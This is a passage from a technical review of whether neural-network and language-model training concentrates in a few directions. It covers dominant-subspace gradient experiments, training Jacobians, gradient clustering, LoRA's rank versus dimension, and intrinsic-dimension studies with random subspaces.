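Training stopped making progress when restricted to the dominant directions. When restricted to the remaining directions (the bulk), it lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, even though this discarded most of every update. Training accuracy at the switch was only about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both networks still had more to learn.

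Song and colleagues explain this with a two-parameter loss, L = ½(1000x² + y²), which is the average of the losses on two examples, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. Training starts at x = 1 and y = 1, with a step size of 0.0001. Each full-batch step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999, so x soon approaches zero while y has hardly changed. After that, reducing the loss further depends almost entirely on lowering y.

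If each step uses both examples, x stays near zero and the gradient, (1000x, y), points along y. If each step uses one example at random, the 100xy term moves x by about 0.01 per step while y is still near 1, and x ends up about 0.02 from zero. The gradient there is roughly (23, 1), and x accounts for 99.8% of its squared length. But the x component only undoes the noise by pushing x back toward zero. A run that updates only x can't bring the loss below 0.5, because y doesn't change.

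Larger steps don't solve the problem because, with full batches, any step size above 0.002 makes x overshoot further each time and diverge. y would diverge only with a step size above 2, so the steep direction limits how fast training can move along the shallow one.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation in real networks. When they switched from training on random batches to training on the full dataset, the gradient's alignment with the dominant directions disappeared almost immediately, and it returned when they reintroduced random batches. This is consistent with the measurements of Gur-Ari and colleagues, who computed gradients on the full dataset but at points that noisy training had reached, a little way up the valley wall.

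Large step sizes may also cause this alignment. Song and colleagues found strong alignment in full-batch training, which has no sampling noise, when the step size was large enough to make the weights oscillate along the dominant directions. Again, training stalled when restricted to those directions and succeeded when restricted to the bulk.

The optimizer also affects how far the model moves along each part of the gradient. For the transformer, Song and colleagues calculated effective step sizes for the dominant part and the bulk. With plain gradient descent, the step size was 0.01 for both. With Adam, it averaged 0.0004 for the dominant part and 2.7 for the bulk. A language model trained with Adam may therefore move least, for a gradient of a given size, along the directions that dominate the raw gradient.

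Several other experiments had similar results. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) had already reported that steps along the top directions left the loss about the same or raised it on average, while steps along the rest consistently lowered it. *BSFA* (2025), which proposes a faster training method, scales the two parts separately and finds that most of the learning comes from the bulk. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the test to training in which several machines update their own copies of a model and periodically average them. Keeping only the bulk part of the averaged change worked about as well as keeping all of it.

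The dominant directions still have a function, however. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, removed them from the first step onward. A convolutional network trained this way on 5,000 CIFAR10 images reached a test accuracy of up to 42.4% with a small step size, compared with 42.0% for ordinary SGD. With a step size ten times larger, the best result was 54.4%, compared with 54.8% for SGD. At this larger step size, removing five directions cut accuracy to 38% or less, though removing one, ten or twenty did not.

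Training without the dominant directions was also less stable. Zakarin and Singh found that the curvature kept rising where it would normally have levelled off, and at larger step sizes the loss often diverged. When they mixed the two parts of the gradient in different proportions, more weight on the bulk lowered the training loss, but relatively more weight on the dominant part gave the best test accuracy. Their dominant-only runs did make progress very early in training. A run that switched at step 30 kept improving until about step 50. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the dominant subspace explains how the curvature changes during training rather than the fall in loss.

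Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, formalize the valley picture by proving theorems about quadratic losses with random noise. Updates confined to a subspace lower the expected loss only if the step size is below a threshold, which depends on the curvature and noise in that subspace. If the steep (dominant) directions are much steeper than the remaining (bulk) directions, the dominant subspace almost always has the lower threshold. At step sizes between the two thresholds, updates confined to the dominant subspace raise the expected loss, while those confined to the bulk lower it.

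The same kind of calculation for the loss in x and y gives a step-size threshold of about 0.0001 for x and 0.3 for y, when y is near 1 and x is at its typical distance from zero. The step size of 0.0001 is at the threshold for x, so steps along x don't reduce the loss on average.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, with a constant step size and a distant starting point, the gradient's alignment with the steep directions first falls and then settles at a high level. Their results show that noise and uneven curvature across directions are enough to produce alignment without progress. But the theorems use a quadratic loss, which has the same curvature at every point, unlike the loss of a real network. They also assume that the dominant directions make up a fixed fraction of all dimensions as the model grows, which is quite different from having ten dominant directions out of 90,000.

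A subspace can therefore hold over 90% of the gradient and still be the wrong place to look for a capability. That share also depends on the batch size, step size and optimizer, not just the task. But the success of bulk training doesn't show that learning is high-dimensional, because the bulk contains every direction except the top few, and learning might use only a small part of it.

### Directions that training leaves alone

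Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, found that training changes a network's parameters mostly within a small subspace. They trained a network with 4,810 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, and calculated how much a slight change to each starting parameter would change each final parameter. The resulting 4,810 × 4,810 table is the training Jacobian.

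The singular values of the training Jacobian show how training affects a small change to the initial parameters. Along about 3,000 directions, the singular value was very close to 1, so training left the change almost unchanged in size. Training magnified the change along roughly 500 directions and shrank it along roughly 750. Belrose and Scherlis call the group of 3,000 the "bulk", but Song and colleagues use that word for something else, so this report calls them "inert directions".

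They then trained the network inside subspaces of different sizes. They needed about 300 dimensions to train it effectively when they chose directions along which training cancels nudges. When they instead chose the directions with the largest singular values, they needed about 1,000, including many along which training doesn't magnify nudges. When they chose the inert directions first, training failed until the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, many of which weren't inert.

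This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because in a network of this size with ten classes, their bulk would contain 4,800 of the 4,810 directions, and the 300 that work could all lie within it. Together, the experiments suggest that the ten steepest directions are too few, but that a well-chosen 6% of the dimensions can be enough, at least in a tiny network.

The inert directions depended mainly on the images. Belrose and Scherlis measured the similarity of two subspaces by the average cosine of the angles between them, with random subspaces of the same dimension as a baseline. Networks with different random starting points had inert subspaces much more similar than this baseline, as did two networks with the same starting point when one of them trained on shuffled labels. Replacing the digits with random noise almost eliminated the inert directions.

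If the inputs largely determine which directions training uses, two abilities exercised on similar text might share many directions. Their subspaces would then be less distinct, although results from a digit classifier can't establish this for language models. A direction can also have little effect on one kind of input and matter on another. Moving the trained weights along the inert directions barely changed the network's predictions for ordinary digits, but it did change them for digits with inverted colours.

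Repeating this on a language model is hard in practice because the Jacobian has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters. Computing it also requires differentiating through a complete training run, so the researchers could identify the 300 directions only after training had finished.

### Gradients in language models

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that language models learn discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. They looked for quanta by comparing the gradients of individual tokens, reasoning that two predictions should have similar gradients if the model uses the same internal mechanism for both.

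They used the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back. From the test portion of the Pile, a large collection of text, they chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a probability of at least about 90%. They left out tokens that it could predict by copying a sequence from earlier in the text. For each remaining token, they computed the gradient for the attention and feed-forward layers, scaled it to length 1, and measured its angle to all the others. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 clusters.

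Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were different numbers. In most clusters the predicted token was always the same, but Michaud and colleagues judged from reading them that the reason for predicting it was usually the same too. They also applied the method to a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "one day".

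The clusters are evidence that gradients carry information about skills, but they don't measure how concentrated the gradients are. The algorithm produces 400 clusters whether or not 400 skills exist, and some of the clusters had no clear meaning. With 10,000 tokens, the average cluster has 25 members, so its gradients would span at most 25 dimensions even if they weren't concentrated. The tokens are also unrepresentative, because the model predicted all of them confidently and correctly. Michaud and colleagues chose them partly because they expected each one to depend on a single skill, while most tokens seem to depend on several.

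A simulation in the same paper suggests that gradients within a cluster may be only weakly similar. Michaud and colleagues generated artificial gradients by adding random noise to a shared vector for each skill, then clustered them in the same way. Of the three noise levels they tried, the highest gave cluster sizes most like those of the real model. At that level, the shared vector accounts for only about a fifth of each gradient's squared length. The coarse match between cluster sizes doesn't measure how similar the real gradients are, but the simulation shows that recognizable clusters can form even when most of each gradient lies outside the shared direction.

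*Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, by Weber and colleagues, compares whole tasks instead of single tokens. They trained models with 27, 70 and 203 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical tasks with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. The sentences in each pair, such as "John did not see anything" and "John did see anything", are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. Subtracting the gradient for the ungrammatical sentences from that for the grammatical ones should cancel most of what is unrelated to the rule.

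Weber and colleagues then discarded every parameter for which this difference was smaller than 0.001. On average, 5% of the parameters remained, and they held 81% of what the paper calls the gradient mass. If the entries had followed a bell curve, the largest 5% would have held about 15% of the total by absolute value, or 28% by squared value, so the difference is unevenly spread across parameters. Fine-tuning only the remaining parameters improved each grammatical skill at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, and it harmed the model's general predictions much less.

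This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train one skill selectively, but 5% of 203 million parameters is still a subspace of about 10 million dimensions. The result shows that many parameters matter little for a task, which is a much weaker claim than that the task has a few important directions. Each update also averaged the gradients of all 850 training pairs for a task, so the comparison can't show whether the gradients of individual pairs lie close together.

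The directions of these averaged gradients did predict how tasks affect one another. In all three models, the cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in one task's score after fine-tuning on the other. In the largest model, the correlation was only 0.39 for the proportion of selected parameters that the two tasks share. Two tasks can change the same weights in opposite directions, so this proportion is less informative than the gradients.

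The gradients also reflected grammar more than vocabulary. In the largest model, the pattern of cosines correlated at 0.44 with the linguists' grouping of the tasks and at 0.18 with the number of words the tasks share. Some groups were much more cohesive than others. Training on one form of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") helped with the other forms. But the tasks on binding, which concerns words such as "himself", barely affected each other, so binding would correspond to several unrelated subspaces in these models.

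The number of parameters above the cutoff grew during training, which Weber and colleagues take as a sign that the processing of each task becomes more spread out. They kept the cutoff fixed at 0.001, so the number could also have grown because the differences became larger overall. They acknowledge that the training and test sentences for each task come from the same templates, so the gradients may reflect quirks of a template as well as the grammatical rule.

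Measurements on larger models often describe single weight matrices. *Spectra* (2026) reports singular values for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, at several stages of training. In the deepest feed-forward layer, about 1.5% of the gradient matrix's singular values were roughly 10 to 100 times as large as the rest, which formed a long, smooth tail. That percentage was about the same at every model size.

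The tail's share of the squared length depends heavily on where in that range the gap falls. If all the large values were equal and all the small ones were equal, the tail would hold about 40% of the squared length with a tenfold gap and less than 1% with a hundredfold gap. The regularity across model sizes is striking, but it concerns the rank of matrices that each come from a single gradient. Their singular values can't show whether gradients from many arithmetic problems share a few directions.

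Testing whether gradients concentrate in a few directions requires a separate gradient for each of many examples. Researchers have examined the spectra of gradients from safety, mathematics and code data, mainly to project out parts of those gradients. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko had difficulty telling low dimension from sampling noise at around a billion parameters, which suggests that such spectra need large samples, held-out examples and a random baseline before they count as evidence of concentration.

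## What low-rank adaptation shows

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training far fewer numbers than the model has parameters. It often works about as well as full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and many people take this as evidence that capabilities are low-dimensional. Because LoRA limits how training can change the weights, its success is mainly evidence that such limited changes can be enough.

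### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each weight matrix W₀ and adding a trainable product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The constant α sets the scale of the change. The product BA has rank at most r. Training adjusts only A and B, which together form an adapter with r(m + n) entries. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix.

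A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Let G be the gradient with respect to the whole matrix W. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the gradients for the two factors, which are (α/r)GAᵀ for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A. Because B is zero at the start, A's gradient is zero too, and only B moves in the first step. With plain gradient descent, W changes by

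−η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. Every row of this first update is a combination of A₀'s r random rows. From the second step on, B is no longer zero, so A also moves and the adapter can turn toward directions that reduce the loss. After training, developers can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and get an ordinary matrix of the original size.

### The argument from low rank

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight changes needed for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank". They took the idea from work on intrinsic dimension, in which models learned tasks inside small random subspaces. They tested it on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using adapters on the query and value attention matrices in each layer. The tasks were translating English questions into database queries (WikiSQL) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI).

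| Training | WikiSQL | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 73.4% | 91.3% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.5% | 91.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.8% | 89.5% |

Scores typically varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI. Rank 1 was therefore about as good as full fine-tuning on WikiSQL and better on MultiNLI, and raising the rank to 64 improved the scores almost not at all.

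The success of low-rank adaptation does not necessarily show that each task needs only one direction per weight matrix, or that the ability is therefore low-dimensional. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this inference. It describes LoRA as restricting learning to "an r-dimensional subspace per weight matrix", which barely reduces performance because "the true task subspace is low-dimensional".

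### Why rank is not dimension

This argument confuses the rank of a matrix with the dimension of a set of matrices. The matrices of rank at most r don't form a subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its members. These two matrices have rank 1:

```
1  0        0  0
0  0        0  1
```

The sum of two rank-1 matrices can have rank 2. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has rank at most 1 when ad = bc, and the matrices that satisfy this equation form a curved three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of 2 × 2 matrices.

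To find the dimension of this curved set for larger matrices, start with the r(m + n) entries of A and B. Some of this freedom is redundant, since doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged. More generally, one can replace B with BC and A with C⁻¹A, where C is any invertible r × r matrix. C has r² entries, so the dimension is

r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r)

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 change therefore has 8,191 degrees of freedom, not one. The set of rank-1 changes is also curved, so it doesn't fit in a subspace of that dimension. As in the earlier 2 × 2 example, the matrices with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere are all rank-1, and together they span the whole 16,777,216-dimensional space. A thousand tasks could each need only a rank-1 change, and those changes could all be at right angles to one another.

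Across GPT-3's 96 layers, rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices have about 4.7 million trainable parameters in total. That is less than 0.003% of the model's parameters, but far more than a handful of directions.

The guide's description does hold for activations. A rank-r adapter responds to only r directions in the incoming activations and writes to only r directions in the outgoing ones. But these directions span subspaces of activation space, not parameter space.

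LoRA also learns its directions during training, whereas the sufficiency claim is about a subspace chosen beforehand. LoRA's success shows only that the curved set contains a good solution. If A stayed at its random starting value and only B changed, the updates would lie in a true subspace of mr dimensions, or 4,096 for the rank-1 example. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite work in which training B alone approximates LoRA well. But that subspace would be random, so good performance within it wouldn't identify task-specific directions.

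Several starting subspaces can also work about equally well. *Least but not Last* (2026) compares adapters that start from seven different bands of the pretrained matrices' singular directions, from the largest singular values to the smallest. In one set of results, their accuracy was between 93.3% and 93.7%, slightly above the 92.9% for full fine-tuning. The adapters could have turned toward the same directions during training, but the result is not evidence that any one of the starting subspaces is specific to the task.

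Hu and colleagues found some evidence of shared directions. They compared the directions in A across training runs, using the overlap score from 0 to 1 described earlier. In the middle layer of GPT-3, the top directions from a rank-8 run and a rank-64 run had an overlap above 0.5. For two random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions, the expected overlap is about 0.00008. Most of the other directions did not match. Two rank-64 runs with different random seeds also shared some directions, while two random matrices shared none.

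This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the accuracy scores, because separate runs ended up with some of the same directions. But the runs differed only in rank and random seed, and all used the same dataset. Since the input text limits which directions a gradient can contain, two runs on the same text could share directions whatever ability the model was learning.

### When low rank is enough

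Hu and colleagues didn't expect a small rank to work for every task. They thought that if a model had to learn a language different from the one it was pretrained on, retraining the whole model could certainly beat a low-rank adapter.

Even on ordinary tasks, full fine-tuning slightly outperforms LoRA in some careful comparisons. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 tasks in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on T5-base, a small language model. In another study it cites, which used the same training procedure for both methods and repeated each run with 10 to 20 random seeds, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

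The gap can be much larger when there is more to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and maths. For each subject, they used a dataset of questions with answers and a much larger collection of ordinary text or code. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and put adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They tested coding on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and maths on GSM8K's school word problems.

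| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |

These are the best scores from training runs of different lengths, and the models went through the question-and-answer datasets several times. LoRA at rank 256 closed most or all of the gap with full fine-tuning on those datasets, but not on the larger collections. Lower ranks often fell short even on the question-and-answer datasets. After four passes through the coding questions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. On the maths questions, rank 64 reached 62.4%, close to full fine-tuning.

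In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines looked for a general rule for when LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters lowered the loss about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but fell behind after a number of training steps that increased with rank. The researchers interpret this slowdown as the adapter running out of capacity.

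Baseten (2025), an AI infrastructure company, found a similar pattern when training models to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to underperform full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above still matched it. So the rank a task needs can rise with the amount of training data, as we would expect if rank limits how much information an adapter can store. This makes rank a poor measure of an ability's dimension.

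Reinforcement learning needed the least capacity. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, rewarding correct answers. Rank-1 adapters matched the peak performance of full fine-tuning within experimental noise. With a Qwen3 model on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, adapters of different ranks followed almost the same training curve as full fine-tuning.

The researchers had expected this because a reward carries so little information. Supervised training provides a target for every token, while a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong provides about one bit per attempt. Their MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards provided roughly 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so even the smallest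 adapter had more than enough capacity.

If this explanation is right, rank 1 would suffice for anything a model could learn from that many right-or-wrong rewards, whatever the structure of mathematical ability. The result is therefore weak evidence that mathematical reasoning is low-dimensional. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in LoRA, having announced a LoRA training service the same week (Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

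### The rank of a weight change

Another way to estimate how many directions a task needs is to fine-tune the whole model and measure the rank of the resulting weight change. Biderman and colleagues did this for the model trained on Python code. Explaining 90% of the change in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix typically required 10 to 100 times the rank of an ordinary adapter. This was already true after 250 million tokens, and the rank grew with further training. In one query matrix, explaining 90% of the change required about half of the singular directions.

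Training can change the weights by a matrix of much higher rank than the task needs. Biderman and colleagues showed that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives singular values similar to those from full fine-tuning, and they note that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on MultiNLI. Full fine-tuning scored 87.5%, while low-rank adaptation scored 87.2% at rank 64 and 86.8% at rank 1. The weight change from full fine-tuning consistently had an entropy-based effective rank above 400. Weight changes with very different ranks can therefore give nearly the same score.

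The effective rank also depends on the scaling constant α, which controls the size of the change but not what the model is supposed to learn. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8, an adapter with a nominal rank of 768 had an effective rank below 50. When they set α to twice the nominal rank, the effective rank rose above 100.

The best-scoring rank isn't a reliable measure of the task's dimension either, because a higher rank can lower the score. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites an experiment that trained Phi3, a small language model, on 15,000 examples. Raising the rank from 16 to 32 reduced its average score on eight commonsense tasks from 81.8% to 80.3%. A rank-32 adapter can represent every change that a rank-16 adapter can, so a lack of capacity can't explain the drop. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) tested its own variant of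 LoRA at ranks from 4 to 128 and got the best results at 32 and 64. The peak may depend on overfitting or on the optimizer. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that proving an adapter can express a change doesn't establish how many examples it takes to learn that change.

The most prominent part of the change made by fine-tuning may not be the part the new ability depends on. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often creates "intruder dimensions", singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix that are nearly at right angles to every singular direction of the original, while full fine-tuning almost never produced them among the top ten directions. They took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned maths through rank-256 adapters and shrank the largest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by only 0.1%, and a third of the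 damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions on general text disappeared. With rank-16 adapters, the same edit cut accuracy by 15%.

A large new direction can be almost irrelevant to the skill in one adapter and important in another. It can also interfere with other abilities, so a low-rank change doesn't necessarily affect only one skill. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after a single task. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, performance on the earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks.

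### Differences between weight matrices

LoRA users usually choose one rank for the whole model. However, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, found that some weight matrices in a language model are much easier to approximate with low-rank matrices than others. They connected this to how the gradient's subspace stabilizes during training. They then divided the matrices into two groups by how easy they were to approximate, and found that fine-tuning only the easier group could closely match full fine-tuning and sometimes outperform it.

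The rank of the weight changes also varied within Biderman and colleagues' code model. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that which matrices were adapted mattered more than the adapters' rank. Rank-64 adapters on the query matrices alone scored 70.0% on WikiSQL, compared with 73.4% for rank-1 adapters on both the query and value matrices.

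Thinking Machines found that adapters on feed-forward matrices learned more than adapters on attention matrices, even with about the same number of parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the feed-forward adapters had 240 million parameters at rank 128, and the attention adapters had 250 million at rank 256. An experiment that puts adapters only on attention matrices can therefore make a task seem to need a high rank when the problem is the adapters' placement.

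This unevenness makes it hard to assign a single rank to a capability. It also doesn't reveal which directions belong to arithmetic or translation, because the low-rank structure that Jaiswal and colleagues describe is in weights that the model uses for many capabilities. Even knowing the right rank for every matrix wouldn't give the dimension of a capability's subspace, because the ranks don't determine how changes in one matrix relate to changes in another.

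### A whole ability or a small adjustment

Many useful fine-tuning changes need little capacity. This could be because the abilities are simple, or because the pretrained model already has most of what it needs. In the second case, a small update could bring out a complex ability, much as a one-sentence request can get a bilingual waiter to speak French.

Hu and colleagues' measurements support the second explanation. They took the main directions of a rank-4 adapter in GPT-3 and measured how strongly the original query matrix already acted along them. The original matrix's projection onto these directions had a Frobenius norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest directions. The adapter's change had a norm of 6.91. The model was therefore already using the adapter's directions weakly, and fine-tuning made them about 20 times stronger.

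Reinforcement learning depends even more on what a model can already do. As Thinking Machines points out, a model that never receives a reward learns nothing from this kind of training. If rank-1 training raises a model's maths score, the model must already have been solving some of the problems. The adapter may mainly make successful methods more frequent. Its size would then reflect how much the model had to change, not how much of the model is used to do maths.

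Biderman and colleagues' two maths experiments, which used the same model and the same test, also support this explanation. A rank-64 adapter trained on questions and answers came within two points of full fine-tuning, but even a rank-256 adapter was nine points behind when trained on mathematical web pages. Training on questions and answers produced the higher score and needed the lower rank, so the required rank can't be a fixed property of the ability that GSM8K measures. The gap on web pages doesn't show that this ability is high-dimensional, though. The billions of tokens of web pages contain facts, notation and ordinary prose as well as methods for solving word problems, and the adapter may have lacked the capacity to learn any one of these fully.

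## What training in a few random directions shows

LoRA learns its directions as it trains. A stricter test of sufficiency is to choose the directions at random before training and keep them fixed. Language models often learn new tasks well when they can move along only a few thousand such directions. But if almost any random subspace works, then none of them is specific to the task, so this success is not evidence that each task has a small subspace of its own.

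### Intrinsic dimension

Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. They write the model's parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting point, z is a list of d numbers, and P is a matrix with D rows and d columns. The experimenter fills P with random numbers once and then leaves it alone. Training adjusts only z, which starts at zero, so the model starts at θ₀.

If g is the gradient with respect to θ, the gradient with respect to z is Pᵀg, and a step of gradient descent on z changes θ by −ηPPᵀg. When the columns of P are orthonormal, PPᵀg is the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace they span. The method is therefore the sufficiency test described earlier, with a random subspace instead of a special one.

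Li and colleagues repeated the training with different values of d to find the intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from full training. If full training scores 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. For RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, a matrix P with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random matrix that a computer can multiply by without storing it. Their tasks included MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing and has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000.

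| Model | Intrinsic dimension on MRPC | Intrinsic dimension on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,861 | 9,295 |
| BERT-large | 2,493 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-large | 322 | 774 |

BERT-base has 110 million parameters, so 1,861 directions are less than 0.002% of them. Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a variant that uses some of the d trained numbers to set a separate scale for each layer. This lowered the required d in most cases, and for RoBERTa-large on MRPC it fell to 207. But the variant multiplies trained numbers by one another, so the points it can reach no longer form a subspace.

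Larger models generally needed fewer directions when Aghajanyan and colleagues used the variant to measure the intrinsic dimension of MRPC on eight families of models. These models also differed in their training, and the trend has exceptions. With the original method, BERT-large needed more directions than BERT-base on MRPC.

They also trained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six datasets every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout pretraining, although the tasks stayed the same. It therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and can't be a fixed property of an ability.

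The 90% criterion is also more lenient than it sounds. A model that answers "yes" to every question in MRPC scores 68.4%. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) reports 84.5% for full fine-tuning of BERT-base. Ninety percent of that is 76.0%, which is slightly less than halfway from 68.4% to 84.5%.

### How a random slice meets the solutions

Suppose the points in parameter space where the model does a task perfectly form a set with s dimensions. Training in a random subspace explores a d-dimensional slice through the starting point, and it can succeed only if the slice meets that set. In ordinary three-dimensional space, a random line almost always crosses a given plane, but almost never crosses a given line. In D dimensions, a random slice has a chance of meeting the solutions only if

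d + s ≥ D

If the solution set is flat, like a plane, this condition is also enough.

BERT-base has D = 110 million parameters, and its intrinsic dimension on MRPC is d = 1,861, so the set of solutions would have to extend in all but about 1,861 dimensions of parameter space. A small intrinsic dimension therefore means that the task places few conditions on the parameters, which leaves a very large set of solutions.

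The random directions have nothing to do with paraphrases. Two independently drawn subspaces of 1,861 dimensions would have an expected overlap of only about 0.00002, yet training would usually work in either, so neither is necessary. Such a subspace isn't specific to the task either, since a random subspace with 10,000 dimensions should be enough for BERT-base to learn either MRPC or QQP.

The task might still have a small subspace, and the random directions might each have some component in it. Whether such a subspace exists depends on the shape of the solution set. For example, a model with three parameters might do its task whenever w₁ = 1. The solutions then form a plane, and almost every line through the origin crosses it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But w₁ is still a special direction, because a random line reaches the plane only if it has some component along w₁. Training with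 that component removed would never reach the plane.

A second model could do its task whenever w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1. The solutions form a sphere around the origin, and every line through the origin crosses it, so the intrinsic dimension is again 1. But no direction is special, because moving along any one of the three axes solves the task, and blocking one of them leaves the other two. Training in random subspaces gives the same result for both models, so we can't use it to determine whether a task has a special subspace.

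### Solutions that are good enough

In real experiments, any parameters that score above a threshold are acceptable. A small enough change in any direction from a point above the threshold keeps the score acceptable, so the acceptable points fill a region with all D dimensions. The condition d + s ≥ D then holds even when d is zero, so it can't be used to predict how many random directions training needs. That depends on the region's angular size as seen from the starting point.

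Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, calculated this for regions of different shapes. The simplest is a ball of radius ρ whose centre is at distance R from the start. A random d-dimensional slice contains, on average, a fraction d/D of the squared distance to the centre, so it typically passes within R√(1 − d/D) of it. The slice reaches the ball when this is no more than ρ, which means

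d ≥ D(1 − ρ²/R²)

If the ball's radius is a tenth of the distance from the pretrained model to the ball's center, the slice needs 99% of all dimensions to reach the ball. For 1,861 directions to be enough in BERT-base, the radius would have to be more than 99.999% of that distance, which would put the pretrained model almost inside the ball already. So the region of good solutions can't be round unless fine-tuning barely has to change the model.

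A region that is narrow in k directions and very long in all the others is much easier to hit. A d-dimensional slice only has to match the k narrow coordinates, which means solving k equations with d unknowns. Slightly fewer than k dimensions can be enough, because the region has some width even in the narrow directions. In an artificial problem with 128 narrow directions, Cheng and colleagues found that half of random slices with about 114 dimensions succeeded, whether the whole space had 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 dimensions.

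This fits a loss with a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones, and it explains why a huge model need not have a large intrinsic dimension. But the calculation assumes that the curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network the steep directions may change from point to point, as they do on the sphere, so even if there are only k of them at each point, they need not all lie in one k-dimensional subspace.

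The number of dimensions required also depends on much besides the task:

- When Cheng and colleagues kept the curvature and the distance to the solution fixed but changed the direction in which the solution lay, the number changed by a factor of up to 37.
- A small image classifier needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions with SGD as with AdamW.
- Relaxing the permitted gap in loss from 0.01 to 0.20 reduced the number by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, depending on the model and the kind of random matrix.

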